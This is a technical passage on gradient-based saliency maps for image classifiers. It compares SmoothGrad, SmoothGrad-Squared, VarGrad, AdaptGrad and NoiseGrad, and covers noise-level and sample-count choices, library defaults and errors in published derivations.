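| Function and input | Signed mean | Mean of absolute values | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x, any x | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| x + 0.01 sin(500x), any x | 1 | 3.25 | 13.5 | 12.5 |
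| x² at x = 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ReLU at x = 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| ReLU at x = −0.1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

In a linear model, every copy has the same gradient, so VarGrad is zero for every feature, however important. For the weighted sum 2x₁ − x₂ + 5x₃, SmoothGrad-Squared gives (4, 1, 25) and VarGrad gives (0, 0, 0). The zeros depend on using the raw gradient as the base method. In a linear model, Integrated Gradients multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from a baseline. The noise changes that distance, so the variance of the maps is the squared weight times the noise variance σ².

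The gradient of the rippled function is 1 + 5 cos(500x), and the square of the gradient is 1 + 10 cos(500x) + 25 cos²(500x). Over the noise, the cosine averages to nearly zero and the squared cosine to one half. The mean gradient is therefore about 1, without the ripple, while the mean square is 1 + 12.5 = 13.5. The 12.5 is the variance, which comes from the ripple. The values are the same with σ = 0.01.

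This can badly distort a ranking. For the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.01 sin(500x₃), SmoothGrad gives about (2, −1, 0), SmoothGrad-Squared gives (4, 1, 12.5), and VarGrad gives (0, 0, 12.5). The two variants rank x₃ first, even though its term always stays between −0.01 and 0.01. A sine with the same amplitude but a higher frequency would get an even larger entry, since the mean squared gradient grows with the square of the frequency.

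The function x² at x = 0 is the best case for squaring, because the slopes cancel in SmoothGrad's average but not in SmoothGrad-Squared's.

Two inequalities make the contrast precise. Let T be the variance in the score that comes from the noise in one feature, averaged over the noise in all the others. For a Lipschitz score and the long-run values of both maps,

σ² × (SmoothGrad)² ≤ T ≤ σ² × SmoothGrad-Squared

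The lower bound follows from Stein's lemma, and the upper bound is the Gaussian Poincaré inequality. A bright pixel in a SmoothGrad map affects the score at the scale of the noise, but a dark pixel may affect it too. In a SmoothGrad-Squared map, a dark pixel has little effect, but a bright pixel may also have little effect.

The upper bound can be very loose. With σ = 0.1, the ripple in x₃ has a T of 0.00005 and an upper bound of 0.125. The function x² has a T four times as large, 0.0002, but its SmoothGrad-Squared entry is about 300 times smaller than the ripple's.

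By the identity, the two bounds differ by σ² × VarGrad. The linear model and the ripple show that VarGrad alone doesn't limit how large a feature's effect can be, and that any minimum it guarantees is too small to matter in practice. It is more useful next to a SmoothGrad map, because it indicates where one slope describes the model poorly. Sarpong and Commey similarly say that it marks features whose gradient is locally unstable and often complements SmoothGrad.

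### What VarGrad measures

Seo and colleagues proved a theorem about VarGrad alongside their series for SmoothGrad. For small noise, a feature's gradient entry at a noisy copy is roughly its entry at the clean input plus a sum of second derivatives, each multiplied by the noise in one feature. The clean entry is the same for every copy and adds nothing to the variance. The noise values are independent with variance σ², which leaves

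VarGrad for feature i ≈ σ² × Σⱼ (∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ)²

The leading term is σ² times the sum of the squared second derivatives that involve the feature. The gradient does not appear in this term, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* cites the theorem as showing that VarGrad is independent of the gradient.

This independence can also be shown exactly, without a series. For any σ and any network, adding a weighted sum of the features to the score shifts all the sampled gradients by the same amount, so VarGrad doesn't change. VarGrad is still related to importance in practice. For example, if a network ignores a pixel completely, every sampled gradient for that pixel is zero, and so is the variance.

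The leading term approximates the variance accurately only when σ is small compared with the distance over which the gradient varies. For the rippled function with σ = 0.01, the leading term is 0 at x = 0 and 625 a quarter of a wavelength later, while the true variance is 12.5 at both points.

The later terms in the published series are also incomplete, because their derivation leaves out the covariance between odd powers of the noise, such as ε and ε³, and between different even powers. With σ = 0.001, a quarter of a wave from x = 0, the leading term is 6.25, the first missing covariance is −1.56, and the true variance is 4.92, so the omission matters even when the noise is fairly small.

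For ReLU networks, the leading term gives a VarGrad of zero, which is wrong for the same reason that the SmoothGrad series fails. For a single ReLU at x = −0.1, the true value is 0.13.

For any network, VarGrad equals half the average squared difference between the gradients of two independently drawn copies. Two copies in the same linear piece of a ReLU network have the same gradient, so they contribute nothing. VarGrad depends on how often the noise puts copies into different pieces and how much the gradient differs between those pieces. For the single ReLU, it peaks at 0.25 when the input is at the kink. At x = 0.3, where the gradient is almost always 1, it is 0.001.

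### The spectral argument for squaring

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* gives theoretical reasons to prefer squared gradients. One is that positive and negative gradients can cancel when averaged, as they do in functions like x². Another is that the sign of an averaged gradient can depend on σ, and an entry that changes sign as σ increases must be zero at some σ.

The score −x + 0.01 sin(500x) shows how this happens. At x = 0, its raw gradient is 4, its smoothed gradient is −1 with σ = 0.01, and its smoothed gradient is zero with σ ≈ 0.0036. The mean square at that last noise level is about 11.5. Adding signed maps made with different values of σ can cause the same cancellation, which squaring prevents. A zero entry can still be correct, though, because the best-fitting line at that noise level is flat.

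The paper also derives a formula for the mean squared gradient:

E[(∇f(x + ε))²] = 4π² ∫ ‖ω‖² S_f(ω) S_√p(ω) dω

S_f(ω) is the score's power at frequency ω, meaning how much of its variation has that frequency. S_√p is the same quantity for the square root of the noise density. For Gaussian noise, S_√p is proportional to exp(−8π²σ²‖ω‖²), with ω in cycles per unit. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad-Squared, like SmoothGrad, responds mainly to a band of frequencies that σ determines.

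This formula gives the wrong result for the ripple. In terms of the angular frequency ω used earlier, the exponential is exp(−2ω²σ²). The ripple has ω = 500, so with σ = 0.01 the exponential is exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². The formula therefore makes the ripple's contribution practically zero, but direct calculation gives 12.5.

The error is in the paper's appendix. The derivation blurs the gradient by convolving it with √p, then finds the power spectrum of the result. It treats the total power of this blurred gradient as equal to the mean squared gradient. But the mean squared gradient is the integral of (∇f × √p)², in which the gradient is multiplied by √p rather than convolved with it. In effect, the derivation squares the gradient after blurring it, whereas SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them.

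Another sign of the problem is that the formula gives the same value at every input, since moving a function sideways does not change its power spectrum. With very little noise, the mean squared gradient should be close to the square of the raw gradient, which for x + 0.01 sin(500x) is 36 at some inputs and 0 at others. The appendix does describe it as counterintuitive that the expression has the same form for any noise-free kernel.

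SmoothGrad-Squared keeps the full amplification of fast variation that makes raw gradients speckled. For a ripple with gradient 5 cos(500x), the squared gradient is 25 cos²(500x) = 12.5 + 12.5 cos(1000x). Averaging over noise removes the oscillating part and leaves the constant 12.5. More generally, the averaging only redistributes the squared gradient among nearby inputs, so its total over all inputs does not depend on σ.

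The paper's examples do look smoother as σ increases, but this needs another explanation. One possibility is that averaging over a wider neighborhood evens out local differences in the squared gradient. The paper also uses the incorrect formula to justify its rule for choosing σ, so that justification fails.

The paper also uses the formula to prove that changing σ can reverse SmoothGrad-Squared's ranking of two features. That conclusion is correct even without the formula. For the score x₁² + 0.5x₂ at x₁ = 0, the entries for x₁ and x₂ are 4σ² and 0.25, so x₂ ranks first when σ is below 0.25 and second when it is above.

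### Conflicting names in papers and software

The name SmoothGrad-Squared has two incompatible definitions. Hooker and colleagues square each gradient and then average. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, cite them for the method but define it as the element-wise square of the SmoothGrad map. For the rippled function, squaring before averaging gives 13.5 and squaring afterward gives 1. Squaring afterward ranks pixels in the same order as the absolute value of the mean, so results for one version are weak evidence about the other.

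"SmoothGrad" can also mean an average of magnitudes. *BayesGrad* (Akita, Nakago and colleagues, 2018), which explains predictions about molecules, defines SmoothGrad as the average length of the gradient for each atom. Sarpong and Commey's definition also averages absolute values, although they warn about what this does. They then write that both SmoothGrad and VarGrad can be viewed as estimates of a smoothed model's gradient, which is wrong for VarGrad and for SmoothGrad as they define it.

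VarGrad shares its name with an unrelated 2020 method for estimating gradients in variational inference, a technique for fitting probability models. FOR-SIGHT-AI's documentation for its Interpreto library and OpenXAI's *var grad* page both mistakenly cite the 2020 work as the source of the saliency method.

Software defaults cause more trouble because the user may never see the formula. Google's PAIR group maintains the SmoothGrad researchers' own library, whose smoothing function has a setting called "magnitude" that is on by default. This setting makes the function average squared gradients, as Hooker and colleagues noted of the original code. Users therefore get SmoothGrad-Squared unless they turn the setting off, which gives the signed mean in the 2017 paper. The SmoothGrad class in MONAI, a medical imaging library, also has "magnitude" on by default.

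Another library, InterpretDL, averages the signed gradients and takes absolute values only for display. DEEL-AI's *SquareGrad* is SmoothGrad-Squared under another name. Its *VarGrad* divides by n − 1 instead of the n in the definition above, which scales every entry by the same factor and does not change their ranking.

Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, offers the signed mean, the mean square and the variance in a wrapper that works with many base methods. It computes the variance as the mean square minus the squared mean. When the true variance is zero, rounding can leave tiny nonzero values, and rescaling the map for display would turn them into a meaningless pattern.

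The wrapper's formulas are correct, but it applies them to the base method's output, and Captum's raw-gradient method returns absolute values by default. Wrapping that method for SmoothGrad therefore gives the mean of the absolute values, which for the rippled function is 3.25 instead of 1. Wrapping it for VarGrad gives their variance, about 3 instead of 12.5. SmoothGrad-Squared is unaffected because squaring removes the sign. Passing abs=False when calling the wrapper gives the standard SmoothGrad and VarGrad.

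## Choosing the noise level and the number of samples

A SmoothGrad user has to choose the noise level σ, which determines which smoothed model the map describes, and the sample count n, which determines how accurately the map describes it. Smilkov and colleagues chose the usual settings, 10% to 20% noise and about 50 copies, by eye. To choose σ, they compared maps of five gazelle photographs at several noise levels, with 50 copies each, and judged that 10% to 20% best balanced sharpness against keeping the structure of the photograph. To choose n, they fixed the noise at 10%, increased the number of copies, and saw little change beyond 50. They added that the ideal noise level depends on the image, even for the one network they were judging.

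Benchmarks with known answers, such as CLEVR-XAI, let researchers pick the settings that score best. Ordinary photographs don't come with known answers, so most users either copy the values from the 2017 SmoothGrad paper or adjust the settings until the map looks right.

### Converting σ to the scale of the input

The percentages are fractions of the range of pixel values, so the σ used in the code depends on how the pixels are stored. Many ImageNet networks expect normalized inputs, z = (x − μ)/s, where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of each color channel over the training images. Noise with standard deviation σ in x has standard deviation σ/s in z. The usual values of s are 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue.

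| Pixel scale | σ for 15% noise |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.15 |
| 0 to 255 | 38 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet-normalized | 0.66 red, 0.67 green, 0.67 blue |

Adding noise with σ = 0.15 after normalizing the input gives a noise level of about 3.4% instead of 15%. The code runs without an error, but the map looks more like the raw gradient than it should. The safest way to avoid this is to add the noise before normalizing.

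The amount of noise also depends on whether the percentage refers to the range of the image or of the dataset. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* computes the 2017 rule from the largest and smallest values in the image. At 10% noise, a foggy photograph with values between 0.3 and 0.7 would then get a σ of 0.04, instead of the 0.1 it would get from the full range of 0 to 1. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, use a range for the whole dataset, from −2.12 to 2.64 after normalization. The lower limit is black in the red channel and the upper limit is full brightness in the blue channel, so no single channel covers the whole range, and 15% of it is about 16% noise on the original scale. That difference is harmless, but leaving out the pixel scale may not be. Beylier and colleagues report 20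 copies and σ = 0.1 without giving the scale. This is 10% noise if pixels run from 0 to 1, but only 0.04% if they run from 0 to 255, which would give practically the raw gradient.

### The neighborhood is not small

At 15% noise, the distance between a 224 by 224 color photograph and its noisy copies is about 58 (σ√d). Turning a black square of 34 by 34 pixels white would move the image about as far. For comparison, *SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) used networks trained to withstand adversarial changes, which are small changes to the input chosen to fool a network. The training allowed changes of length 3.

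Random noise is less destructive than its length suggests. If the score were a weighted sum whose weights form a vector of length W, random noise with σ = 0.15 would move it by about 0.15W, while an adversarial change of length 3 could move it by 3W. Random noise spreads its length over all 150,528 directions, so very little of it falls in any direction that strongly affects the score. The effect of the noise on a real network is hard to predict from its length alone.

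For an MNIST digit, with 784 pixels, the same 15% gives a length of only 4.2, but the noise is no milder. An object in a photograph usually covers thousands of pixels, and averaging over a 10-by-10-pixel patch cuts the noise by a factor of ten. The strokes of a digit are only a few pixels wide, which leaves much less to average over. Most of an MNIST image is also pure black, so the noise pushes about half of the values there below the valid minimum. Smilkov and colleagues compared noise levels separately for MNIST, and there is no good reason to use the same percentage for both datasets.

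A direct check on σ is to count how many noisy copies keep the predicted class, which takes no more computation than averaging their scores. If all 50 copies keep the class, the true proportion is probably above 94%. If only half keep it, the map largely describes how the network responds to images it would label as something else, and σ is too high for most purposes. Passing the check is weaker evidence about σ than failing it, because the network can predict the same class while relying on different parts of the image.

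### Evidence that the settings change the map

Bansal and colleagues used 1,735 ImageNet photographs to measure how much maps change with the settings. They tested two ordinary networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and a robust version of each, trained to resist adversarial changes. All four networks classified every photograph correctly.

A test of the noise level's effect compared maps at σ = 0.2 with maps at 0.1 and 0.3. The maps changed much more for the ordinary networks than for the robust ones. The rank correlation between maps, which measures how closely they agree on the order of the pixels, was 2.5 times as high for the robust GoogLeNet as for the ordinary one. In the photograph where the two ResNets differed most, more noise made the robust network's map smoother and the ordinary network's map noisier.

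Sampling error can explain why a map becomes noisier with more smoothing. Raising σ shrinks the average gradient of any part of the function that varies quickly, but the spread of the individual gradients can stay just as large. For the rippled function x + 0.01 sin(500x), the ripple's average gradient falls to almost nothing as σ grows, while the variance of the individual gradients levels off at 12.5. With a fixed number of copies, sampling error then makes up a larger share of the map.

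To test the sample count, they fixed σ at 0.15 and compared maps from 50 copies with maps from 100, 200, 500 and 800. The robust networks' maps were nearly identical at every count. The ordinary networks' maps were less consistent, even where they looked stable. In one example, the pixel-by-pixel difference between 50 and 800 copies was over five times as large for the ordinary ResNet as for the robust one. So pixel values can keep changing beyond 50 copies even when there is "little visible change" in the map.

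Bansal and colleagues also found that, as the number of copies grew, the ordinary ResNet's SmoothGrad maps became up to 1.4 times as similar to the robust ResNet's raw gradients. They warn that this could mislead users because the two networks are quite different, with ImageNet accuracy of about 76% for the ordinary one and 56% for the robust one. The warning is fair, but the finding doesn't show that smoothing erases real differences. Random error in a map lowers its similarity to any map with structure, so removing the error raises the similarity even if the underlying difference stays the same.

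Dataset averages can hide this sensitivity. The study scored each map on how well it located the object and on how the class probability changed as pixels were deleted or inserted in order of importance. Across SmoothGrad and three other methods, changing a setting shifted a single image's location score by about half the score's average value for ordinary networks, and by about a third for robust ones. The dataset averages showed little of this variation, presumably because gains on some images offset losses on others. A setting with a good average score may therefore still be a poor choice for a particular image.

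### Contradictions between noise levels

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* shows that SmoothGrad-Squared maps of the same ImageNet photographs differ visibly as the noise level σ changes, and argues that such maps can contradict one another. The proof uses two pixels with equal total influence on the score, one through slow variation and the other through fast variation. The fast pixel ranks higher when there is little noise, and adding more noise reverses the order.

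This reasoning relies on the paper's incorrect formula for squared gradients, although SmoothGrad-Squared can reverse a ranking for other reasons, as the score x₁² + 0.5x₂ did. For ordinary SmoothGrad the reasoning is sound, and the reversal can happen inside the recommended range. Take the score

S(x) = x₁ + 0.2 sin(10x₂)

At x₂ = 0, SmoothGrad gives x₁ an entry of 1 at every noise level and x₂ an entry of 2 exp(−50σ²). The entry for x₂ is 1.21 at 10% noise (σ = 0.1) and 0.27 at 20% noise (σ = 0.2), so SmoothGrad ranks x₂ as more important than x₁ at 10% but less important at 20%. The order changes at about 12% noise.

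Neither map is wrong, because each gives the slopes of the best-fitting plane for changes of a particular size. They differ because the sine term resembles a steep line over short distances but not over long ones. Publishing one of them as the explanation is a problem. According to the paper, users are tempted to look for settings that give the explanation they already expect.

### Matching σ to the model's spectrum

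One of the paper's two remedies takes the choice of σ out of the user's hands. It treats σ as selecting a band of frequencies and looks for the band that best matches the network's spectrum, meaning how much of the score's variation occurs at each frequency. The measure of match is cosine similarity, which divides the overlap of the two by their sizes. For Gaussian noise, the paper reduces this to

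similarity ∝ σ^(5/2) × (sum of the SmoothGrad-Squared map)

The steps are these.

1. Choose a grid of noise levels.
2. Compute a SmoothGrad-Squared map at each level and add up its entries.
3. Multiply each total by σ^(5/2).
4. Use the σ with the largest product.

A user can do this for one image or average the products over a dataset. The spectral paper averaged them over 10,000 ImageNet validation images. It blended each image with noise instead of adding noise to it, so the image fades as σ rises. Its σ values, such as 0.5 for one example image, are therefore not comparable with the 2017 percentages. On Food101, a collection of food photographs, the paper reports better pixel-deletion and insertion scores with this method than with the standard 10% rule.

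Because the method relies on the incorrect formula, it can fail even for a linear score. The squared gradient is then the same at every σ, so the product in step 3 grows without limit as σ increases, and the method returns the largest noise level on the grid. The same happens with the ripple once σ is well above its wavelength. The product can peak only if the squared gradients eventually shrink faster than σ^(5/2) grows, for instance because the noise has removed whatever the network was responding to. There is no reason to call the chosen σ optimal, although it is reproducible and might still be useful in practice.

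### Averaging over noise levels

The other remedy, SpectralLens, avoids choosing a single σ. It averages SmoothGrad-Squared maps over many noise levels, which the paper draws uniformly between 0 and 1. The paper lists the computation needed to run the network at many noise levels as a drawback. A version that needs less computation would draw a new σ for every copy and average the squared gradients. This has the same expected value and takes only n backward passes for n copies, though it may need more copies for the same accuracy.

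Averaging over σ replaces the choice of σ with a choice of range, so it does not remove the inconsistencies, although the paper says it does. For the score x₁² + 0.5x₂ at x₁ = 0, SpectralLens gives x₂ an entry of 0.25. The entry for x₁ is 4/3 when σ is uniform between 0 and 1, but only 0.05 when σ is uniform between 0 and 0.2. The ranking reverses again, this time because the upper limit changed. The default range is also very wide, with only a tenth of the draws between 10% and 20% noise and half above 50%.

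The paper's companion map, ArgLens, seems more informative. It gives the noise level at which each pixel's SmoothGrad-Squared entry is largest, so it keeps the information about scale that the average loses. According to the paper, a low value suggests that the network's use of that pixel is fragile. In two of the paper's examples, the network responds to slower variation in an animal's nose or eye than in the rest of the head, which the paper interprets as evidence that those features are more stable for the network.

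### Keeping the samples in the valid range

Zhou and colleagues start instead from the problem that Gaussian noise can push pixels below black or above white, to values no photograph contains. In 1,000 ImageNet images with 20% noise, this happened to 12.6% of pixel values, and every image had some out-of-range values. If pixel values were spread evenly over the range, the share would be about 0.8 times the noise level, or about 8% at 10% noise and 16% at 20%.

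They call this share the method's inherent noise and say it causes the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps however many copies one averages. This is more a definition than a finding, because the network computes an ordinary gradient for an out-of-range pixel, and the study doesn't measure how much of the remaining speckle comes from such pixels.

Their remedy, AdaptGrad, gives every pixel value its own noise level:

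1. Find the distance from the value to the nearer end of the valid range.
2. Divide that distance by a constant, which is 2.24 at the recommended setting, to get σ for that value.
3. Draw noise with these individual standard deviations, and average the gradients as in SmoothGrad.

The constant comes from a confidence level c, which they set to 0.95. They describe c as the probability of staying in range, but their formula applies the inverse error function to (1 + c)/2 instead of c, so each value stays in range with a probability of at least 97.5%. For evenly spread pixel values, the average share of noisy values out of range drops from 16% to 1.4%.

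On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-gray value gets σ = 0.22, a value of 0.1 gets 0.04, and pure black and pure white get no noise. AdaptGrad therefore can't smooth out fluctuations that come from a black or white pixel's own value. Suppose x₃ is black in the toy score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.01 sin(500x₃). SmoothGrad reduces the misleading gradient entry for x₃ from 5 to nearly zero, while AdaptGrad leaves it at 5. Most MNIST pixels are black, so AdaptGrad should stay close to the raw gradient on that dataset. In a test of whether maps stay the same when the inputs shift by a constant, the raw gradient scored 0.3483, AdaptGrad 0.3480 and SmoothGrad 0.3625.

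On ImageNet, the main numerical result is that AdaptGrad's maps are sparser, meaning they concentrate on fewer pixels. With the network VGG16, sparseness was 0.561 for AdaptGrad, 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.542 for the raw gradient. Sparseness is weak evidence of faithfulness. AdaptGrad also adds less noise overall, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping pixel values in range. With evenly spread pixel values, its root-mean-square noise level is about 13%, against the 20% that Zhou and colleagues used for SmoothGrad. Testing SmoothGrad at 13% would show whether less noise alone explains the difference. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that AdaptGrad may keep more of the raw gradient's noise and that c must still be chosen empirically.

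The result is still the gradient of a smoothed model, but the smoothed model differs for every image because the noise levels depend on the pixels. Clipping the noisy copies to the valid range instead would bias them. At 15% noise, a black pixel would become 0.06 brighter on average.

### Sampling error

The number of copies is an easier choice, because a user can measure the error. Let s be the standard deviation of one feature's gradient across noisy copies. The copies are independent, so the variance of a sum of n gradients is ns². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves s²/n, and the standard error of the SmoothGrad entry is

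s/√n

The table applies this to a feature whose gradients have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5.

| Copies (n) | 1/√n | Standard error | Chance that the sign is right | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.258 | 1.29 | 78% | 15 |
| 50 | 0.141 | 0.71 | 92% | 50 |
| 300 | 0.058 | 0.29 | over 99.9% | 300 |

The first 50 copies remove 86% of the error of a single gradient. Another 50 remove only a further 4% of that original error, which is probably why people stop seeing changes at about 50 copies. Zhou and colleagues also saw a VGG16 map settle at 50 to 70. The remaining error can still be large compared with the entries themselves. In this example, reducing it to a tenth of the entry would take 2,500 copies.

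Taking absolute values turns sampling error into brightness. A pixel whose true entry is 0, with the same standard deviation of 5, would have an average brightness of 0.56 after 50 copies, more than half that of a pixel whose true entry is 1. A faint haze over the background may therefore be only sampling error.

Squared maps have less relative sampling error than signed ones. If a pixel's gradients follow a bell curve centered near zero, the relative error of its SmoothGrad-Squared entry is √(2/n) for n copies, or 20% for 50 copies. This is another reason squared maps can look cleaner than signed ones without being more faithful.

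A program can estimate the standard error for each pixel as √(VarGrad/(n − 1)), using the gradients it already has. This estimate fails for functions like the steep ramp, where usually no copy lands on the slope, so both the entry and its estimated error are zero.

### Does the guarantee need a factor of the dimension?

Agarwal and colleagues give a sample count that is sufficient in theory. If G bounds the gradient, then

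n ≥ C (G/ε)² ln(d/δ)

copies bring the whole map within a distance ε of its long-run value, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C is a constant and d is the number of features.

The published proof does not establish this because its result omits a factor of d. The proof bounds the error in each entry separately and then combines the bounds, so for the whole map to be within ε, it needs every entry to be within ε/√d. The number of copies grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so n must be multiplied by d. With explicit constants, δ = 0.05 and ε = G/10, the argument gives about 3,100 copies without the factor and 470 million with it for a 224 by 224 color image. Using 3,100 copies guarantees only that no single entry is off by more than ε.

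The stated result may still be true, depending on what G bounds. If G bounds only the size of each entry, the extra factor is unavoidable in the worst case. For example, suppose the score is a sum of separate zigzag functions, one for each feature, so that every gradient entry is G or −G, practically at random. The squared errors then add up to about dG²/n, so n has to grow with d.

If G bounds the length of the whole gradient vector, which is how the same paper uses it in its robustness theorem, the result is correct and a different proof works. The variances of all the entries then add up to at most G², so the average squared distance between the map and its long-run value is at most G²/n. Replacing one copy can change that distance by at most 2G/n, and a standard result called McDiarmid's inequality turns this into a guarantee:

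n ≥ (G/ε)² × (1 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))²

This doesn't depend on d at all. For the same δ and ε, it gives about 1,200 copies.

Even the corrected guarantee is of limited use for choosing n, because G is the largest gradient norm anywhere and a typical SmoothGrad map may have a norm far below a tenth of G. The measured standard error is a better guide.

### Cost

Each copy takes one forward and one backward pass, so a map from 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a raw gradient. The copies are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. The extra computation hardly matters for one image, but the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set require 2.5 million backward passes. Halving the error always takes four times as much computation, except with methods that smooth the network itself and need no sampling.

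### A tuning procedure

Choosing the settings that produce the best-looking map favors maps that show what the viewer expected to see. The following procedure uses only numbers computed before anyone looks at a map.

1. Fix the class, the score and the way of combining the gradients. Write down the pixel scale.
2. Choose a grid of noise levels, such as 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. Compute two maps at each level with 50 copies each, using a different random seed for every map.
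3. At each level, record the share of copies that keep the predicted class and the average score. Drop the levels at which many copies lose the class. A cutoff of 90% is a reasonable start, and a larger σ also moves the smoothed model further from the network.
4. Compute the correlation r between the two maps at each remaining level, before taking absolute values. A low r means that much of what either map shows is sampling error.
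5. Increase n until r is acceptable. With k times as many copies, the expected correlation is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), a formula that psychologists know as Spearman–Brown. If r is 0.5 with 50 copies, reaching 0.9 takes about 450.
6. Compare maps from different noise levels. Sampling error lowers these correlations too, so divide each one by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between seeds at the two levels. For example, a correlation of 0.5 between levels with r₁ = 0.8 and r₂ = 0.7 becomes 0.67.
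7. If the corrected correlations are close to 1, the choice of σ matters little in this range, and any of the remaining levels will do. If they are not, show the maps from the lowest and highest remaining levels side by side, and rely only on the features that rank high in both.
8. Report σ with its pixel scale, n, the correlation between seeds and the share of copies that kept the class.

With five noise levels, two seeds and 50 copies, the first round takes 500 backward passes per image. For a large dataset, a user can run the procedure on a random sample of images and then use the chosen settings for the rest.

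## Adding noise or smoothing elsewhere: other base methods, weights, activations and training

SmoothGrad adds noise to the input and averages raw gradients. Researchers have also averaged other kinds of map, added noise to the network's weights, replaced the sampling with a formula, and trained networks whose raw gradients are smoother without averaging. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe many such methods as explanations of a smooth surrogate for the network. This description fits some of the methods better than others, and the surrogate can differ between methods.

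### Averaging other base methods

SmoothGrad's formula works with any base method that returns one number per feature. Averaging over n noisy copies takes n times as much computation as running the base method once. This is a lot for Integrated Gradients, which already computes a gradient at each of many points on the path from the baseline to the image. With 50 points and 50 noisy copies, one smoothed map takes 2,500 backward passes.

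Integrated Gradients is popular partly because its entries add up to f(x) − f(b), where b is the baseline. If noise is added to the image but not to the baseline, the entries of the averaged map add up to f_σ(x) − f(b), which combines the smoothed model's score at the input with the original model's score at the baseline. For example, if the score is x² and the baseline is 0, Integrated Gradients gives 0 at x = 0, but the average over noisy copies is σ².

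Adding the same noise array to both the image and the baseline fixes this. The noise then shifts the whole path, the gradients along it average to those of the smoothed model, and the result is exactly the Integrated Gradients map of f_σ. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) starts each path at a random point near the origin. The resulting map's entries add up only approximately, which the review considers acceptable because random noise is hardly evidence for or against any class.

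*SmoothLRP* (2021) averages the results of layer-wise relevance propagation over 50 noisy copies of the input, with σ = 0.05. Relevance propagation passes the output score backward through the network, dividing it among the inputs at each layer.

*The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) measured the effect of averaging on three base methods. The study trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, on the maps from each method and scored how well the network learned them. Averaging over noisy copies raised the score by 0.130 for the raw gradient, 0.041 for the gradient multiplied by the input, and 0.031 for Integrated Gradients. The small gain for Integrated Gradients makes sense because that method already averages gradients along a path. However, removing random detail makes any map easier for an autoencoder to learn, so the scores are weak evidence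 of faithfulness.

Averaging can't restore information that the base method discards. For the score −ReLU(x), Guided Backpropagation gives 0 at every input because it drops the negative gradient arriving at the ReLU. Averaging its results over noisy copies therefore also gives 0, although the slope is −1 whenever x is positive.

### The inherited response to a constant shift

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested whether maps change when the numbers that encode an image change but the network's behavior does not. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. The second network had the same weights as the first, but its first-layer biases canceled the shift:

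b₂ = b₁ − w·m

Here m is the shift, w is the vector of a first-layer neuron's weights, and b₁ and b₂ are its biases in the two networks. The two networks score every digit identically and have the same raw gradients, so a reliable method should produce the same map for both.

Raw gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed this test. The gradient multiplied by the input failed because it gives no attribution to pixels with the value 0, which are the black background in the first network's inputs and the white strokes in the second's. Integrated Gradients passed with a black image as the baseline, which shifts along with the data, and failed with an array of zeros as the baseline.

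SmoothGrad passed or failed along with its base method. If the base method gives the two networks identical maps at every input, the averages are identical too. If the maps differ, the averages usually do too. For the gradient multiplied by the input, the two maps differ by m × ∇f(x) at each pixel before averaging and by m × ∇f_σ(x) afterward, so smoothing makes the unwanted part of the map look cleaner without removing it.

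Kindermans and colleagues also used shifts that varied from pixel to pixel. When the shift was a checkered pattern, the pattern appeared in the Integrated Gradients maps for every baseline they tried, including the black image.

Kindermans and colleagues write that SmoothGrad always inherits the sensitivity of its base method. It can also add a sensitivity of its own when σ is set as a percentage of the range of values in the image, as some code does. Subtracting 1 from every pixel leaves that range unchanged, but adding a checkered pattern can widen it. This raises the noise level and changes the SmoothGrad map even though the raw gradients are the same, which would not happen with a fixed σ.

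### Noise in the weights

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, left the image alone and perturbed the network. Their method averages the maps that M perturbed networks give for the clean image:

NoiseGrad(x) = (1/M) × [A(x; W₁) + … + A(x; W_M)]

A is the base method and each W is a randomly altered copy of the trained weights. The steps are these.

1. Choose the weight noise σ_w by measuring how much it hurts accuracy. Bykov and colleagues recommend a drop of about 5% of the distance between the network's normal accuracy and chance. For a ten-class network with 92% accuracy, that means noise that lowers accuracy to about 88%.
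2. Multiply every weight by its own random factor, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ_w.
3. Compute the map for the clean image with the altered network.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 and average the maps. Bykov and colleagues found 10 repetitions sufficient.

FusionGrad adds noise to the input as well as the weights, and halves both noise levels. It averages over N noisy copies of the image for each of the M altered networks. This takes N × M backward passes, or 100 if N and M are both 10.

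The accuracy rule comes from a hypothesis about why SmoothGrad works. Bykov and colleagues noticed that the usual 10% to 20% noise lowers accuracy significantly, so some noisy copies must cross the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They suggest that SmoothGrad benefits from collecting gradients at the boundary because the function is steepest there. This is plausible for probabilities, but the argument is weaker for logits, whose gradients don't inherently peak at the boundary. Under this hypothesis, the extra weight that probability maps give to damaged copies is a benefit, although it seemed like a defect earlier.

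Weight noise smooths some features more than others. In the rippled score 0.01 sin(500x₃), changing the weight 500 by 10% has the same effect on the sine as changing x₃ by 10%. At x₃ = 0.5, that change shifts the sine by about four wavelengths, so the ripple's gradient averages to almost nothing. But 10% of zero is zero, so NoiseGrad leaves the misleading entry at 5 when x₃ = 0.

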